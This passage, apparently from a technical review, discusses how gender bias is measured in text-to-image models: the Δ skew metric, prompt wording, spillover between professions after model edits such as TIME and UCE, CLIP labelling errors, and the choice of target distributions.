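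Δ hides these differences because it pools the five prompts before comparing the total with 50%. Over all five, 52% of the designers were women, which gives a Δ of 0.04, although the two prompts would separately have Δs of 0.52 and 0.68. A user who asks for a laughing designer nearly always gets a man, regardless of the proportion in paintings. Calculating Δ for each prompt and then averaging would reveal these differences, but each prompt would need many more images, because with 24 even a perfectly balanced prompt has an expected Δ of 0.16.

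Prompt wording also helps to explain why so many edits missed their target. The search for λ used only "A photo of a nurse". If it succeeded, about half the nurses generated from that prompt were men, yet 92% of those generated from the five test prompts were women. Tuning λ on several wordings would probably reduce such failures.

Small changes in wording can shift the mix of men and women even when a prompt names no profession. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, compared four neutral descriptions, including "a person" and "a human being", and found markedly different mixes. Gandikota and colleagues counted 50 men in 100 pictures of a "person" and 88 in 100 of a "successful person". Editing how a model depicts a "CEO" does not directly change its tendency to depict a "successful person" as a man.

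### Spill between professions

Editing one profession changes others. TIME's edit to software developers, for example, also made the model generate more female CEOs. Professions with the same stereotypical gender tended to affect one another most. This is one reason TIME's average Δ was 0.48 when one model was edited for all 35 professions with a single λ, compared with 0.28 when each profession was edited separately. UCE's preservation list is meant to address the same problem.

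It is debatable whether this spill is a fault. A provider who objects to stereotypes in general would welcome more female CEOs as a by-product of the developer edit. Orgad and colleagues present a similar effect as a success when an edit to "physician" carries over to surgeons and neurologists. But if a provider had already balanced the genders of CEOs, the developer edit would undo that work.

Evaluators can use Δ to judge individual cases, because each profession has its own target. Suppose the developer edit raised the share of women by 10 points in all the other professions. The result for CEOs would improve, from 4% to 14%, but the result for designers would get worse, from 52% to 62%. An evaluator could measure every profession before and after each edit and report how many moved towards their targets and how many moved away. Negative prompts in TIMED don't allow this distinction, because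 any green cat is a failure.

An edit meant to change one attribute of the people in a model's images can also change others. *BiasConnect* (2025) found that reducing one bias made others worse in more than 29.4% of cases. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) scores this effect for each pair of attributes, such as gender and age, and uses the scores to plan corrections. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SDXL Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL. About 51% of the tennis players it generated were women, but the share was 56% when the prompt specified a white player, 40% for a Black player, 35% for an East Asian player and 22% for a South Asian player. If a correction for race produced the four groups equally often with these shares, only about 38% of the players would be women, so gender would become less balanced. A test of such edits therefore has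 to count combinations, such as South Asian women, as well as each attribute separately.

### Prompts that name a gender

An edited model should still draw a woman when the prompt says "a female nurse". Δ does not measure this, so a model that ignored the stated gender and chose one at random would still score almost perfectly on neutral prompts.

Orgad and colleagues therefore separately tested prompts that specify a gender. After edits that favoured men, prompts for "a female [profession]" produced women 99.7% of the time, compared with 100% before. After edits that favoured women, the corresponding figure fell from 94% to 88.4%. The failure rate in the second case nearly doubled, from 6% to 11.6%, although they describe the two results as similar.

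Two studies also test whether models follow prompts that state a gender. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) covers 83 occupations and reports both the skew for neutral prompts and a mismatch rate, the share of gendered prompts that give the wrong gender. It also compares the mismatch rates for men and women, because an average could hide failures that mostly affect one gender. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports a drop in the mismatch rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.84% to 0.06%. Stable Diffusion XL had no mismatches to correct, and only the skew improved. Newer models may therefore follow a stated gender reliably but still strongly favor one gender when the prompt doesn't specify it.

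### Labels and targets

All these scores depend on a classifier that sorts people into two groups by appearance. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out non-binary people, and warn that assigning visual features to them could create new stereotypes. Appearance also cannot show how a real person identifies, so *F* measures only how the classifier labels the depicted people.

*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) points out that CLIP assigns one of the two labels to every picture, even one with no person in it. People can handle these cases better. For *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), researchers labelled 15,000 images from six newer models by hand and replaced the 68 that showed nobody or showed both men and women. They found no androgynous figures, and the models tended to exaggerate sexual characteristics. The exaggeration makes labelling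 easier, but it is also a stereotype that cannot be detected by counting men and women.

CLIP's gender labels matched people's on all 100 images in a test by He and colleagues, but Luo and colleagues measured its accuracy at 87.2% on 1,000 images chosen to cover all races and ages. Several newer vision-language models reached 97% to 100% on the same 1,000 images. If CLIP mislabelled 12.8% of both men and women, a model that drew 4% women would appear to draw 16%, because CLIP would mislabel many more men than women. The model's Δ would appear to be 0.68 instead of 0.92. CLIP must have done better in TIME's test, since it found women in only 1.6% of the pictures of labourers.

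Even small measurement errors can matter when two methods have similar results. On about 2,000 hand-labelled images from Stable Diffusion, Teo and colleagues found that CLIP's estimate of a gender's share was off by up to 9.14% of its true value. Correcting for CLIP's known error rates reduced that error to 0.05%. They also found that some improvements claimed for earlier image generators were smaller than the measurement error.

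In tests by Luo and colleagues, CLIP was much worse at labelling race (71.4% correct) and age (37.9%). Gandikota and colleagues showed examples of UCE's effect on racial variety but chose not to score it, because they considered automatic labels too unreliable. Luo and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on labelled faces and raised accuracy to 98.6% for race and 95.2% for age, so researchers can now score such edits numerically.

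Researchers must also choose which mix to aim for. Orgad and colleagues aim for 50% women in every profession, whereas Luo and colleagues compare the pictures with US labour statistics. If women held 30% of the jobs in an occupation, a model that drew 30% women would match the statistics exactly but have a Δ of 0.4. Neither target is neutral, because an even split departs from the present workforce and labour statistics preserve one country's existing imbalances.

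The formula also affects how serious a skew looks. Luo and colleagues treat the shares in the pictures and in the target as vectors *p* and *q* and calculate

score = ½ (*p* · *q* / (‖*p*‖ ‖*q*‖) + 1)

If the target is an equal split of men and women, a model that never draws women scores ½(0.707 + 1), or about 85 out of 100, even though its Δ is 1, the worst possible value. The overall scores in *BiasIG*, which also include race and age, range from 82 to 93, so a gain of a few points may represent a large change in the pictures.
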